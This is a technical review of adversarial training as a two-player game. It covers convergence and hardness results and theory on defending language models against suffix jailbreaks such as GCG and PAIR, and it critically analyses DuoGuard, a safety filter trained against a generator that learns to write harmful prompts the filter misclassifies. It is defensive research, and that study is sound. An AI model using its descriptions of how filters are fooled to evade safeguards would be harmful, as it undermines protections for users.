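Balcan and colleagues themselves studied alternating best responses in a simple learning problem. Each item has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and a list of features. Feature $x_i$ has the average value $y\mu_i$, and once the label is known the features are independent of one another. The classifier is linear, with weights $w$, and the attacker chooses a function $\delta$ that shifts each feature of each item by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker tries to raise, and the classifier to lower, the payoff

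$$U(\delta,w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w^{T}(x+\delta(x,y))\big)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where the first term is a standard loss and the second is a penalty on large weights. They call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label. For a text filter, a non-robust feature might be a word that is slightly more common in harmful texts and that an evader can easily drop.

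The strongest attack on a linear classifier shifts every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. If $\varepsilon=0.02$ and a feature with $\mu_i=0.01$ has a positive weight, the attacker moves the feature's average in the positive class from 0.01 to −0.01. This reverses the feature's correlation with the label, so the retrained classifier can't give it a positive weight. If the new weight is negative, the attacker starts again from the original data and moves the average up to 0.03, so the next retrained classifier can't give it a negative weight.

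Balcan and colleagues prove that this happens to every non-robust feature in every round. The feature's weight either switches sign or becomes zero, because if it had the opposite sign to the feature's average in the shifted data, setting it to zero would reduce the penalty without raising the loss. The weights can therefore converge only if those on the non-robust features shrink to zero.

They then describe data on which alternating training can fail to converge. One robust feature matches the label with probability $p$, and many non-robust features are each weakly correlated with it. If $\varepsilon$ is more than twice the average of each weak feature, the attack reverses these correlations and makes them stronger. Using the weak features therefore helps the retrained classifier. With enough of them and a large enough penalty $\lambda$, the classifier keeps some weight on them in every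 round, and training never converges.

Yet this game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by $\mu_i$, so that its average is zero in both classes, and shifts the robust features by the full $\varepsilon$. The best classifier for the shifted data ignores the non-robust features, so the attacker gains nothing by shifting them differently. The general theorems of the previous section don't apply because the payoff is not concave in the attacker's choice, so Balcan and colleagues construct the equilibrium directly.

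They also prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier. If $(\delta_u,u)$ and $(\delta_v,v)$ are both equilibria, then

$$U(\delta_v,u)\le U(\delta_u,u)\le U(\delta_u,v)\le U(\delta_v,v)\le U(\delta_v,u),$$

so all four payoffs are equal. That makes $u$ and $v$ both best responses to $\delta_u$, and the penalty on large weights ensures that there is only one best response. A separate theorem states that this classifier puts no weight on non-robust features, which is what Balcan and colleagues mean by calling the equilibrium robust.

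Alternation fails here because the attacker overshoots. The strongest attack on the last classifier creates a new pattern for the next classifier to learn, while the equilibrium attack leaves no pattern. One solution is to put the formula for the strongest attack into the loss, which becomes

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w^{T}x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

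where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The attack now changes as soon as the weights do, so only an ordinary minimisation remains. Balcan and colleagues prove that its solution also ignores the non-robust features. For neural networks no such formula is available.

In an experiment with 2,000 dimensions, $p=0.7$, $\mu=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, Balcan and colleagues found that alternating training gave a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. The direct minimisation gave 70% on both, which is the most the robust feature allows, since that feature is right 70% of the time. The robust classifier is therefore 30 points less accurate on unaltered data.

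The gap was smaller on real images. This test used linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 64/255. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% with the direct method and 20% with alternation. When the limit was 128/255, accuracy fell to 0% with both methods.

The results depended heavily on how long each side trained before the other moved. These classifiers took five gradient steps per round. With one step per round, the two methods had similar accuracy under attack, and alternation got worse with each additional step. The proof therefore applies most directly to procedures that train one side nearly to completion before returning to the other. Methods that take small steps on both sides may avoid this failure, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

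*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) suggests that something similar happens in deep networks. Their robustness to attacks on new data can decline late in training, which the paper attributes to the networks memorising non-robust features after the learning rate drops. It also notes that existing equilibrium theory covers only toy models with static players.

### Convergence for very wide networks

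For neural networks, the main positive results concern networks so wide that training barely moves their weights. Near its initial weights, such a network's output is almost linear in the weights, so a loss that is convex in the output is almost convex in the weights too. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) used this in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* to prove a bound for adversarial training with any attack algorithm. In each round, the network takes one gradient step on the items the algorithm has altered.

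Write $L_{\text{att}}(W_t)$ for the network's average loss on the altered items in round $t$, and $L_{\text{worst}}$ for the average loss under the strongest permitted attack. Let $W_*$ be the weights with the lowest $L_{\text{worst}}$ in a region around the starting point, and let $\gamma$ be any desired accuracy. With enough width and enough rounds, and with high probability over the random starting weights,

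$$\min_{t\le T}L_{\text{att}}(W_t)\;\le\;L_{\text{worst}}(W_*)+\gamma.$$

The proof relies on the same idea as multiplicative weights. Let $L_t(W_*)$ be the loss that the fixed weights $W_*$ would have had on the items altered in round $t$. Gradient descent on nearly convex losses has low regret compared with any fixed choice of weights in the region, so

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_{\text{att}}(W_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(W_*)+\gamma\;\le\;L_{\text{worst}}(W_*)+\gamma.$$

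The second inequality holds because no attack can do more damage to $W_*$ than the strongest one. The result follows because the best round is at least as good as the average. The attack algorithm can be crude or even discontinuous.

The result bounds the loss only on the training items and only against the attack used in training. It holds for the best round, but not necessarily for the last. The bound is useful only if $L_{\text{worst}}(W_*)$ is small. Gao and colleagues derive this for two-layer networks by assuming that a related family of functions contains a robust classifier.

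The required width for a network with $H$ layers grows as $R^9H^{16}/\gamma^7$, where $R$ sets the size of the region. If the hidden constant were 1, a ten-layer network with $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$ would need $10^{23}$ neurons per layer. The width needed to make $L_{\text{worst}}(W_*)$ small can also grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduces the exponential width and running time to polynomial under further assumptions, again for the loss on the training data.

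A later result casts doubt on whether robust classifiers exist so close to the starting point. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) studied two-layer networks in which each neuron's weights stay within order $1/\sqrt{m}$ of their random starting values, where $m$ is the width. For $d$-dimensional inputs of length 1, a change of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to flip the network's prediction, and an attacker can find it with one gradient step. With high probability, every network in this region has an error rate of at least 90% under such attacks, even if it is accurate on unaltered data.

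Wang and colleagues say that, if the technical differences between the two settings don't matter, Gao and colleagues' assumption that a robust classifier exists may be false. But their theorem applies only to widths between roughly $d^{2.4}$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$. If the constants in these limits were 1, no width would satisfy both until $d$ reached about three million. Their experiments give more practical support, since accuracy fell sharply once the change to the input reached a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ and improved when the weights could move further from their starting values. The image classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained kept much of their accuracy under attack, so successful adversarial training probably moves the weights further than this theory allows.

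### How hard the general problem is

Without near-linearity or some other special structure, finding even a local solution can be intractable. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies smooth payoffs that are neither convex for the minimising player nor concave for the maximising player. It proves that deciding whether a min-max point exists, even an approximate one, is NP-hard. Approximate local min-max points exist if the approximation is loose enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

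PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, each node of a huge directed graph has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, which must exist. Following the arrows works but can take exponentially long, and no fast method is known. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a game that need not be zero-sum is as hard as any problem in this class.

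The hardness proof originally needed coupled constraints, in which one player's choice limits what the other may choose. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that with such constraints the problem is hard even for a bilinear payoff, the kind in the small game. But filter training doesn't normally have coupled constraints, because the filter's weights don't limit what the generator may write. The problem could still have been easy when each player had separate limits.

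Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, ruled this out by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The problem is only to find a point where neither player could gain more than a small amount by moving, judging by the slope of the payoff there. Gradient training for both players would stop at such a point, but the point need not be a Nash equilibrium, since a player might still gain from a larger move.

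The proof was difficult mainly because the players have opposite goals. Earlier hardness proofs for equilibria made one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game, if one player gains by moving closer, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead built a payoff from two problems already known to be PPAD-hard. Any resting point of the game gives a solution to one of these problems, so a fast method for finding resting points would solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

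Ordinary minimisation is easier because each small enough gradient step lowers the loss, and the loss can't fall forever. When one player pushes the payoff down and the other pushes it up, no quantity has to improve at every step, and the players can cycle. These are worst-case results, so the contest between a particular filter and generator may be easy to solve. But a proof that training converges quickly has to use some special property of that contest, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast solution.

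### Recent theory for language models

Recent theory of adversarial training for language models mostly avoids the two-player problem. It either replaces the attacker's best response with a formula or assumes that training finds the best possible weights. It also replaces the language model with a linear transformer, a simplified version of the networks such models use. The transformer's prompt contains solved examples of a small numerical task and a new case to solve.

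Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, used this approach to study attacks that add a string of text to the end of a harmful request. In their model, the prompt has $N$ examples of a linear relation in $d$ dimensions, and the attacker adds $M$ more examples and shifts each by a limited amount. The transformer has one layer. They replaced the loss under the strongest attack with an upper bound that has an explicit formula, and proved that training on this bound converges from a particular kind of starting point. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples and the later attack uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the trained model's error under attack is at most

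$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

The last term depends on the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. They conclude that training against suffixes with a length of order $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to defend against suffixes with a length of order $M$.

This reads too much into the bound, which may indicate how error changes with suffix length but doesn't show that the trained model performs well. When $M_{\text{train}}=\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$, the last term is of order $N^2$, which is large for a long prompt. The more exact version of the bound also never falls below $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is the total variance of the inputs. A model that ignored the prompt and always answered zero would have an error of only $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ under any attack.

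The experiments are more convincing. Fu and colleagues trained five language models against GCG, an automated search for harmful suffixes. The training suffixes were 5 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the suffixes used to attack the trained models were up to 120 tokens long. The attack success rate rose with the predicted ratio, with a correlation above 0.7 for every model. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate by at least 30%, even for the longest attack suffixes. The pattern was less consistent for other attacks. On Llama-3-8B, none of the four other suffix attacks showed a significant correlation, partly because training had already cut the success of some of them to nearly zero. Against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, training cut the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 84% to between 42% and 55%, but longer training suffixes did not steadily lower it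 further.

Searching for text is slow, so some developers instead add small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, asked why this protects against attacks made of real text. They added an embedding matrix to the one-layer transformer and again trained it on an upper bound. If training allows changes of size $\varepsilon$ to the embeddings and the later attack shifts $M$ of the $N$ examples by up to $\rho$, the error is at most

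$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ measure how much the trained embedding matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them.

For a fixed embedding matrix, a larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the first term. But training with a larger $\varepsilon$ can also change the matrix, and no increase in $\varepsilon$ removes the constant term. Fu and Wang kept $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 in their main experiments, so those experiments don't test this prediction. They instead tested another implication of the bound, that a model should be more robust if its $\sigma_i$ are neither too large nor too small. They added a penalty on the spread of the $\sigma_i$ and compared the result with ordinary embedding-space training on six language models.

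The results were mixed. On Vicuna-7B, the penalty raised the quality score for ordinary answers from 36.7% to 65.1%, but the GCG attack's success rate also rose, from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the quality score fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. The version with the penalty also weighted the safety part of the loss at 0.1 instead of 0.5, which could explain some of these differences. Changing the penalty's strength had little effect.

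A stronger theorem covers classification, which is closer to what a filter does. In the model of Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, the prompt contains $N$ unaltered labelled examples, and the attacker may shift only the new item that the transformer has to classify. The transformer trains on $T$ tasks whose data have the same bell-shaped distributions, rotated at random. If it has enough layers and training finds the weights with the lowest adversarial loss, its error under attack on a new task exceeds the lowest possible error by at most an amount of order

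$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac1N.$$

Ordinary training leaves a fixed gap in all but the simplest cases, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers to classify images. On Caltech-256, a standard image collection, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 78.0% to 74.6%. Kumano proves separately from the theorem that gradient training finds the best weights, but only for a two-layer model in which training adjusts a single matrix.

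## What has been proved for a harmful-content classifier trained against a text generator?

The convergence results above need a convex payoff, a very wide network or a formula for the strongest attack. The main theorem for text filters relies instead on the penalty that keeps the generator close to its reference model. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *DuoGuard* that if this penalty is strong enough, a filter and a generator that keep playing best responses to each other approach a Nash equilibrium quickly. Deng and colleagues published a revised version at AISTATS in 2026 as *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*.

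Labelled examples of harmful text are plentiful in English but scarce in other languages, so they used a generator to produce more.

### The seed data and the payoff

Training starts from a seed dataset of about 2.06 million labelled texts from public collections. English makes up 81.4% of it, French 8.9%, Spanish 5.2% and German 4.5%. To keep the filter from relying on alarming words, Deng and colleagues included medical and legal questions as harmless examples and reduced the number of harmful examples containing words like "kill" and "suicide". They also removed duplicates and any overlap with the test sets.

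The generator receives a seed text $x$, its label $y$, and a target language for the new text $\tilde{x}$. It is instructed to write a new prompt in the same domain and tone that better suits speakers of the target language, rather than translate $x$. To preserve the label, there is one set of instructions for writing harmful prompts and another for safe ones.

The filter reads $\tilde{x}$ without seeing the seed. Its loss is $-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})$, which is about 0.1 when it gives the correct label a probability of 90%, 0.7 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. The generator's reward equals this loss. The payoff in the objective from the first section, $F$, is the average loss minus the $\beta$-weighted penalty. The filter can't affect the penalty, so the game is zero-sum with payoff $F$.

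### The two best responses

Suppose first that the generator is fixed. Let $\rho(x,y)$ be the probability of drawing the seed $x$ with label $y$, and $p_\phi(\tilde{x}\mid x,y)$ the probability that the generator turns it into $\tilde{x}$. The filter's best response is

$$p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})=\frac{\sum_x\rho(x,y)\,p_\phi(\tilde{x}\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\sum_x\rho(x,y')\,p_\phi(\tilde{x}\mid x,y')}.$$

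This is the posterior probability of the label, the probability that the text $\tilde{x}$ came from a seed with that label. If a text comes from harmful seeds three times as often as from harmless ones, the best filter gives it a 75% probability of being harmful.

If $P$ is the posterior on a given text, the filter's average loss on that text is the entropy of $P$, which measures how uncertain the label is, plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)$. The filter can't change the entropy, and the KL term is zero when $p_\theta=P$ and positive otherwise. So even the best filter has a positive loss on any text that both harmful and harmless seeds can lead to.

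Now fix the filter. The generator's best response is

$$p_\phi(\tilde{x}\mid x,y)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x}\mid x,y)\;p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})^{-1/\beta}}{Z(x,y)},$$

where $Z(x,y)$ is the sum of the numerator over all texts and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Call this distribution $p^*$. For any other distribution $p$ that the generator might use on the same seed, expanding the logarithms gives

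$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p}[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x,y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $p=p^*$. The generator therefore starts from what the reference model would write and gives more weight to texts on which the filter does badly.

The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the generator favors texts that the filter handles badly. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two texts, and the filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The generator then writes the second text 1.25 times as often as the first with $\beta=10$, 9 times as often with $\beta=1$, and 81 times as often with $\beta=0.5$. However badly the filter handles a text, the generator will never write it if the reference model never would.

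Substituting the generator's best response into the payoff leaves a problem for the filter alone:

$$\min_{p_\theta}\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\rho}\Big[\log\sum_{\tilde{x}}p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x}\mid x,y)\,p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})^{-1/\beta}\Big].$$

As $\beta$ grows, this approaches the filter's average loss on the reference model's own texts, and minimizing that loss is ordinary training on synthetic data. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the loss on the worst text that the reference model could write from each seed. A filter at equilibrium therefore minimizes a loss between the average case and the worst case, and $\beta$ determines how close it is to each.

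### A game with two texts

An invented game with two possible texts, A and B, shows how the best responses interact. Half the seeds are harmful and half are harmless. The reference model turns a harmful seed into A 80% of the time and into B 20% of the time, and does the reverse with a harmless seed.

A filter trained on the reference model's output gives A an 80% probability of being harmful and B an 80% probability of being harmless. The generator then gets a higher reward for the unusual choice, which is B for a harmful seed and A for a harmless one, so it shifts towards that choice. Let $s$ be the generator's probability of making the usual choice. By symmetry, the filter's best response is to assign probability $s$ to each text's usual label. If the current odds are $o = s/(1-s)$, the odds after both players respond are $4\,o^{-1/\beta}$.

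With $\beta=2$, $s$ starts at 80% and moves to 66.7%, 73.9%, 70.4% and 72.2%, converging to an equilibrium at 71.6%. With $\beta=1$, it alternates between 80% and 50% forever. With $\beta=0.5$, the swings grow, and $s$ moves from 80% to 20%, then 98.5%, then 0.1%.

The equilibrium exists in all three cases, at odds of $4^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$, so training at small $\beta$ fails only because it doesn't reach the equilibrium. The equilibrium is also unsafe. When $\beta=2$, a filter that flags A and passes B at equilibrium misses 28.4% of harmful texts and flags 28.4% of harmless ones. When $\beta=0.5$, both rates are 38.6%.

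### Existence

Deng and colleagues work in the tabular setting with finitely many texts, so both players' sets of choices are compact and convex. The payoff is convex in the filter's probabilities because $-\log$ is convex. It is concave in the generator's probabilities because the expected loss is linear in them and the payoff subtracts a convex divergence.

The conference version applies the minimax theorem, which gives the game a value $v$. Let $p_\theta^*$ be a filter that does best in the worst case and $p_\phi^*$ a generator that does the same. Then for every generator $p_\phi$ and every filter $p_\theta$,

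$$F(p_\phi,\,p_\theta^*)\;\le\;v\;\le\;F(p_\phi^*,\,p_\theta).$$

Substituting $p_\phi^*$ on the left and $p_\theta^*$ on the right gives $F(p_\phi^*,p_\theta^*)=v$. The same inequalities then imply that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

The first version used a fixed-point argument like the one described earlier. The two best-response formulas together define a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves some pair of strategies unchanged, and that pair is an equilibrium.

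Neither argument needs a large $\beta$. The equilibrium is also unique for any positive $\beta$, provided that the generator at equilibrium gives every text a nonzero probability. Under that condition, the formulas above allow each player only one best response, so the argument that Balcan and colleagues used for linear classifiers applies.

### Convergence

The convergence proof measures how strongly each player reacts to a change by the other. If a small change in the filter causes a smaller change in the generator, which causes a still smaller change in the filter, the process settles. The proof doesn't require each reaction to be smaller, only that the two together shrink the change. It uses five conditions:

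- The possible seed texts and the possible generated texts are both finite in number.
- The filter gives each label a probability of at least $\gamma>0$ on every text.
- The normalising sum $Z(x,y)$ is at least $\delta>0$ for every seed and label.
- Every generated text has an overall probability of at least $\alpha>0$, where the overall probability is $\sum_{x,y}\rho(x,y)\,p_\phi(\tilde{x}\mid x,y)$.
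- All seed texts are equally likely, so with $X$ of them no pair of seed and label has a probability above $1/X$.

The third condition always holds with $\delta=1$. Each probability $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})$ is at most 1, so raising it to the power $-1/\beta$ gives at least 1, and $Z(x,y)$ is an average of such numbers. The second condition slightly changes the filter's best response, which becomes $\gamma$ wherever the posterior is below $\gamma$. The proof keeps the original formula, but the argument still works because cutting probabilities off at $\gamma$ cannot move two filters further apart.

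Define the distance between two strategies as the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the generator's reaction, the important quantity is the weight $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})^{-1/\beta}$. Its slope, as the filter's probability changes, is at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\gamma^{1+1/\beta}}$$

in size. The slope is steepest where the filter gives the correct label the lowest permitted probability, so a smaller $\gamma$ weakens the bound. Dividing by $Z$ adds a factor of at most $2/\delta$, because a change in the filter alters both the numerator and the sum. Adding up over the $X$ seed texts multiplies the result by $X$. If two filters are a distance $d$ apart, the generators' best responses to them are therefore at most

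$$\frac{2X}{\delta\,\beta\,\gamma^{1+1/\beta}}\;d$$

apart.

A similar calculation works for the filter. The posterior is also a fraction, and its denominator, the overall probability of the text, is at least $\alpha$. If two generators are a distance $d$ apart, the filter's best responses to them are at most $2d/(\alpha X)$ apart. The factor $1/X$ comes from the assumption that all seed texts are equally likely, and it cancels the $X$ in the generator's bound.

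Multiplying the two bounds gives the effect of one full round, in which both players respond once:

$$\kappa=\frac{4}{\delta\,\beta\,\alpha\,\gamma^{1+1/\beta}}.$$

If $\kappa<1$, each round multiplies the filter's distance to the equilibrium by at most $\kappa$, so after $n$ rounds the distance is at most $\kappa^n$ times the original. This process is a contraction, and its convergence is called linear because the logarithm of this bound falls linearly with $n$.

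This convergence is fast. With $\kappa=0.5$, ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of more than 1,000, and with $\kappa=0.9$, 22 rounds cut it by a factor of ten. The averaging methods in the previous section are much slower, and they guarantee only that the average over many filters approaches the equilibrium, whereas here the latest filter does.

The theorem guarantees convergence for "an appropriately chosen" $\beta$. By the formula, this means a large $\beta$: if $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ stay fixed, $\kappa$ falls towards zero as $\beta$ grows. A strong penalty makes the generator respond only slightly to the filter, so the filter has little to respond to.

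The condition $\kappa<1$ is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, and it can be much stricter than necessary. In the two-text game with $\beta>1$, the filter gives every label a probability of at least 20%, so $\gamma=0.2$, and each text has an overall probability of one half in every round, so $\alpha=0.5$. With $\delta=1$, the condition requires $\beta$ to be at least about 42, although the players converge for any $\beta$ above 1. At $\beta=42$, the equilibrium generator has almost stopped attacking, since it makes the usual choice 79.5% of the time, compared with 80% for the reference model.

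The proof is correct, but it covers only the games in which the generator is most restrained. Deng and colleagues trained their generator with $\beta=0.01$. Whether real text can satisfy the other conditions at any useful $\beta$ is a separate question.

### The training procedure

Deng and colleagues built the filter from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a multilingual language model with about half a billion parameters, by replacing its last layer with a classification layer. According to the DuoGuard model card, the filter returns 12 probabilities, one each for categories such as violent crimes, privacy and jailbreak prompts, and an operator can flag a text when the largest exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. The proof instead uses a single binary label. The generator was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with no safety training to stop it from writing harmful prompts.

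In each round, the generator writes eight new texts for every seed. An untrained copy of the generator then rates each text's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the procedure keeps a text only if it scores at most 2 for a harmless seed or at least 3 for a harmful one. The procedure also discards refusals and texts more than 200 characters longer or shorter than the seed.

The current filter labels the remaining texts. Those it mislabels are added to the training data, and a new filter is trained from scratch on everything collected so far, including the original seeds. Keeping the old data makes training more stable, but it departs from the theorem, in which the new filter responds only to the latest generator.

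The generator learns by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. Here the preferred text $\tilde{x}_w$ is one that fooled the filter and passed the harmfulness check, and the other text $\tilde{x}_l$ is normally one that passed the check but didn't fool the filter. If no such text exists for a seed, a text that fooled the filter but failed the check can take its place. Seeds with no preferred text supply no pair. In its usual form, DPO minimises $\log(1+e^{-m})$ over the pairs, where

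$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\phi(\tilde{x}_w\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x}_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\phi(\tilde{x}_l\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x}_l\mid x)}\right].$$

DPO pushes the generator to favour the preferred text more than the reference model does. It has no explicit reward, so Deng and colleagues use an earlier result by Azar and colleagues to connect it to their game. If one text is preferred to another with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)})$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are their respective rewards, DPO has the same optimum as maximising the reward minus the $\beta$-weighted penalty. In the actual procedure, however, the preference is all or nothing, so a text that barely fools the filter counts as much as one that fools it completely. The generator also makes only one pass over the pairs in each round instead of training to the optimum.

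### Benchmark results

Deng and colleagues compared the filter with several others on six benchmarks, using F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The main comparison was with LlamaGuard3, an 8-billion-parameter filter from Meta. Two of the benchmarks, RTP-LX and XSafety, are multilingual, and they translated the other four from English.

| Benchmark | DuoGuard 0.5B, English | LlamaGuard3 8B, English | DuoGuard 0.5B, German | LlamaGuard3 8B, German |
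|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | 75.8 | 82.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | 65.9 | 78.5 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | 61.4 | 48.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | 80.8 | 70.4 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | 87.3 | 50.2 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | 60.4 | 37.8 |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 | 71.9 | 61.3 |

DuoGuard's average lead of 11.5 points in English over a model 16 times as large is impressive but uneven across benchmarks. Without RTP-LX, the lead falls to about 5 points. DuoGuard also leads by 16 points on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, whose training sets were among its seed data. Removing overlap with the test items doesn't remove this advantage, because DuoGuard has still learned from the same kinds of text, labelled under the same rules.

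LlamaGuard3 scores higher than DuoGuard on XSTest and the OpenAI set in both languages. XSTest checks whether filters flag harmless prompts because they look dangerous, and the conference version presents such false alarms as one of the problems its method addresses. The F-measure doesn't show which kind of error lowered DuoGuard's score there.

Averages for the other languages are close to the English one, though the published figures conflict. A summary lists 71.9 for French, 72.7 for Spanish and 73.9 for German, but the German scores on the individual benchmarks average 71.9, so the summary's columns may be in the wrong order. Deng and colleagues also claim that DuoGuard runs 4.5 times as fast as LlamaGuard3 8B, but the times they report, 16.47 and 58.88 milliseconds per input, imply a factor of 3.6.

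The data was also useful for training other models. A 1-billion-parameter filter based on Llama-3.2 averaged 75.7 in English after training on the same data, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen filter averaged 76.2. The 1-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard3, which has the same Llama-3.2 base, scored 45.2. This comparison tests the whole dataset, including the two million seed texts, so it provides little evidence of how much the game contributed.

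### How much the contest contributed

A filter trained only on the seed data had an average F-measure of 63.3. After one round of training on generated texts, the average rose to 70.8, with the largest gains in Spanish and German. After the second round, scores in the three other languages had nearly reached the English score.

In the published algorithm, however, the generator produces the first round's texts before it has had any adversarial training. The 7.5-point gain therefore came from selecting the texts that fooled the filter and from adding data in languages that had little. Only 13% of the new texts were in English, compared with 81% of the seeds. A trained generator first contributes in the second round. The finished filter averages about 73.4 over the four languages, so if Deng and colleagues calculated these averages in the same way, that round added only two or three points.

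Selection seems to matter. Training the filter on all the generated texts, with no quality checks and no preference for texts that fooled it, gave a score of only 64.1 after one round. This comparison removes both kinds of selection at once, so it can't show which mattered more.

An example from Deng and colleagues shows a risk in rewarding texts that the filter gets wrong. The seed is a crude English insult about people who know nothing. A German version that kept the insult intact passed the checks, but the procedure instead selected a garbled sentence about stink bugs. Deng and colleagues argue that such ungrammatical texts reflect real use and make the filter more robust. But a filter that classified this sentence as harmless may have been right, in which case training taught it the wrong answer.

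When the seed-trained filter made mistakes on four French test sets, it was usually confident, giving missed harmful texts a probability of harm near 0 and falsely flagged texts a probability near 1. This supports the choice to look for the filter's errors instead of the texts it is unsure about.

In 2026 the team released the seed data and the first round's data on DuoGuard's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The release should help others separate these effects.

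None of the reported tests measures how close the final filter and generator came to an equilibrium. One could test this by freezing the filter, training a new generator against it with the same penalty, and measuring how much the payoff rises, which at equilibrium would be zero. The six benchmarks don't measure this, because their creators wrote or collected the texts without any knowledge of DuoGuard. The evaluation also includes no adaptive attacker. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't address every risk from adversarial attacks.

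## Do the conditions of the convergence proof hold for real text?

The proof for DuoGuard guarantees that the filter and the generator converge if

$$\kappa=\frac{4}{\delta\,\beta\,\alpha\,\gamma^{1+1/\beta}}<1.$$

Some of the proof's conditions are easy to meet. Texts of limited length are finite in number, training can draw every seed equally often, and $\delta$ can always be 1. The harder conditions involve $\alpha$, the lowest overall probability of any generated text, and $\gamma$, the lowest probability that the filter gives to either label. Deng and colleagues report no values for either, so the calculations below, which are not theirs, put illustrative numbers into the published formula.

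### A thousand possible texts

Probabilities add up to 1, so if the generator can write $N$ different texts, the rarest has a probability of at most $1/N$. That makes $\alpha$ at most $1/N$, so the penalty $\beta$ must exceed roughly $4N/\gamma$. With 1,000 possible texts and $\gamma=0.01$, $\beta$ must be more than about 400,000.

At that strength the generator hardly reacts to the filter, so the filter is in effect training on the reference model's ordinary output. If the filter gives the correct label a probability of 99% on one text and 1% on another, the generator's best response multiplies the odds of the second text relative to the first by $99^{1/400{,}000}$, an increase of about 0.001%.

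The requirement is far stricter for real text. DuoGuard's generator produces eight texts for each of about 2.06 million seeds, or 16.5 million in a round. If those were the only texts it could produce, $\beta$ would have to exceed 6.6 billion. The true number of possible texts is much larger, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ strings of ten words. A language model also doesn't give every text the same probability, so the probability of its rarest text is much lower than one in $N$.

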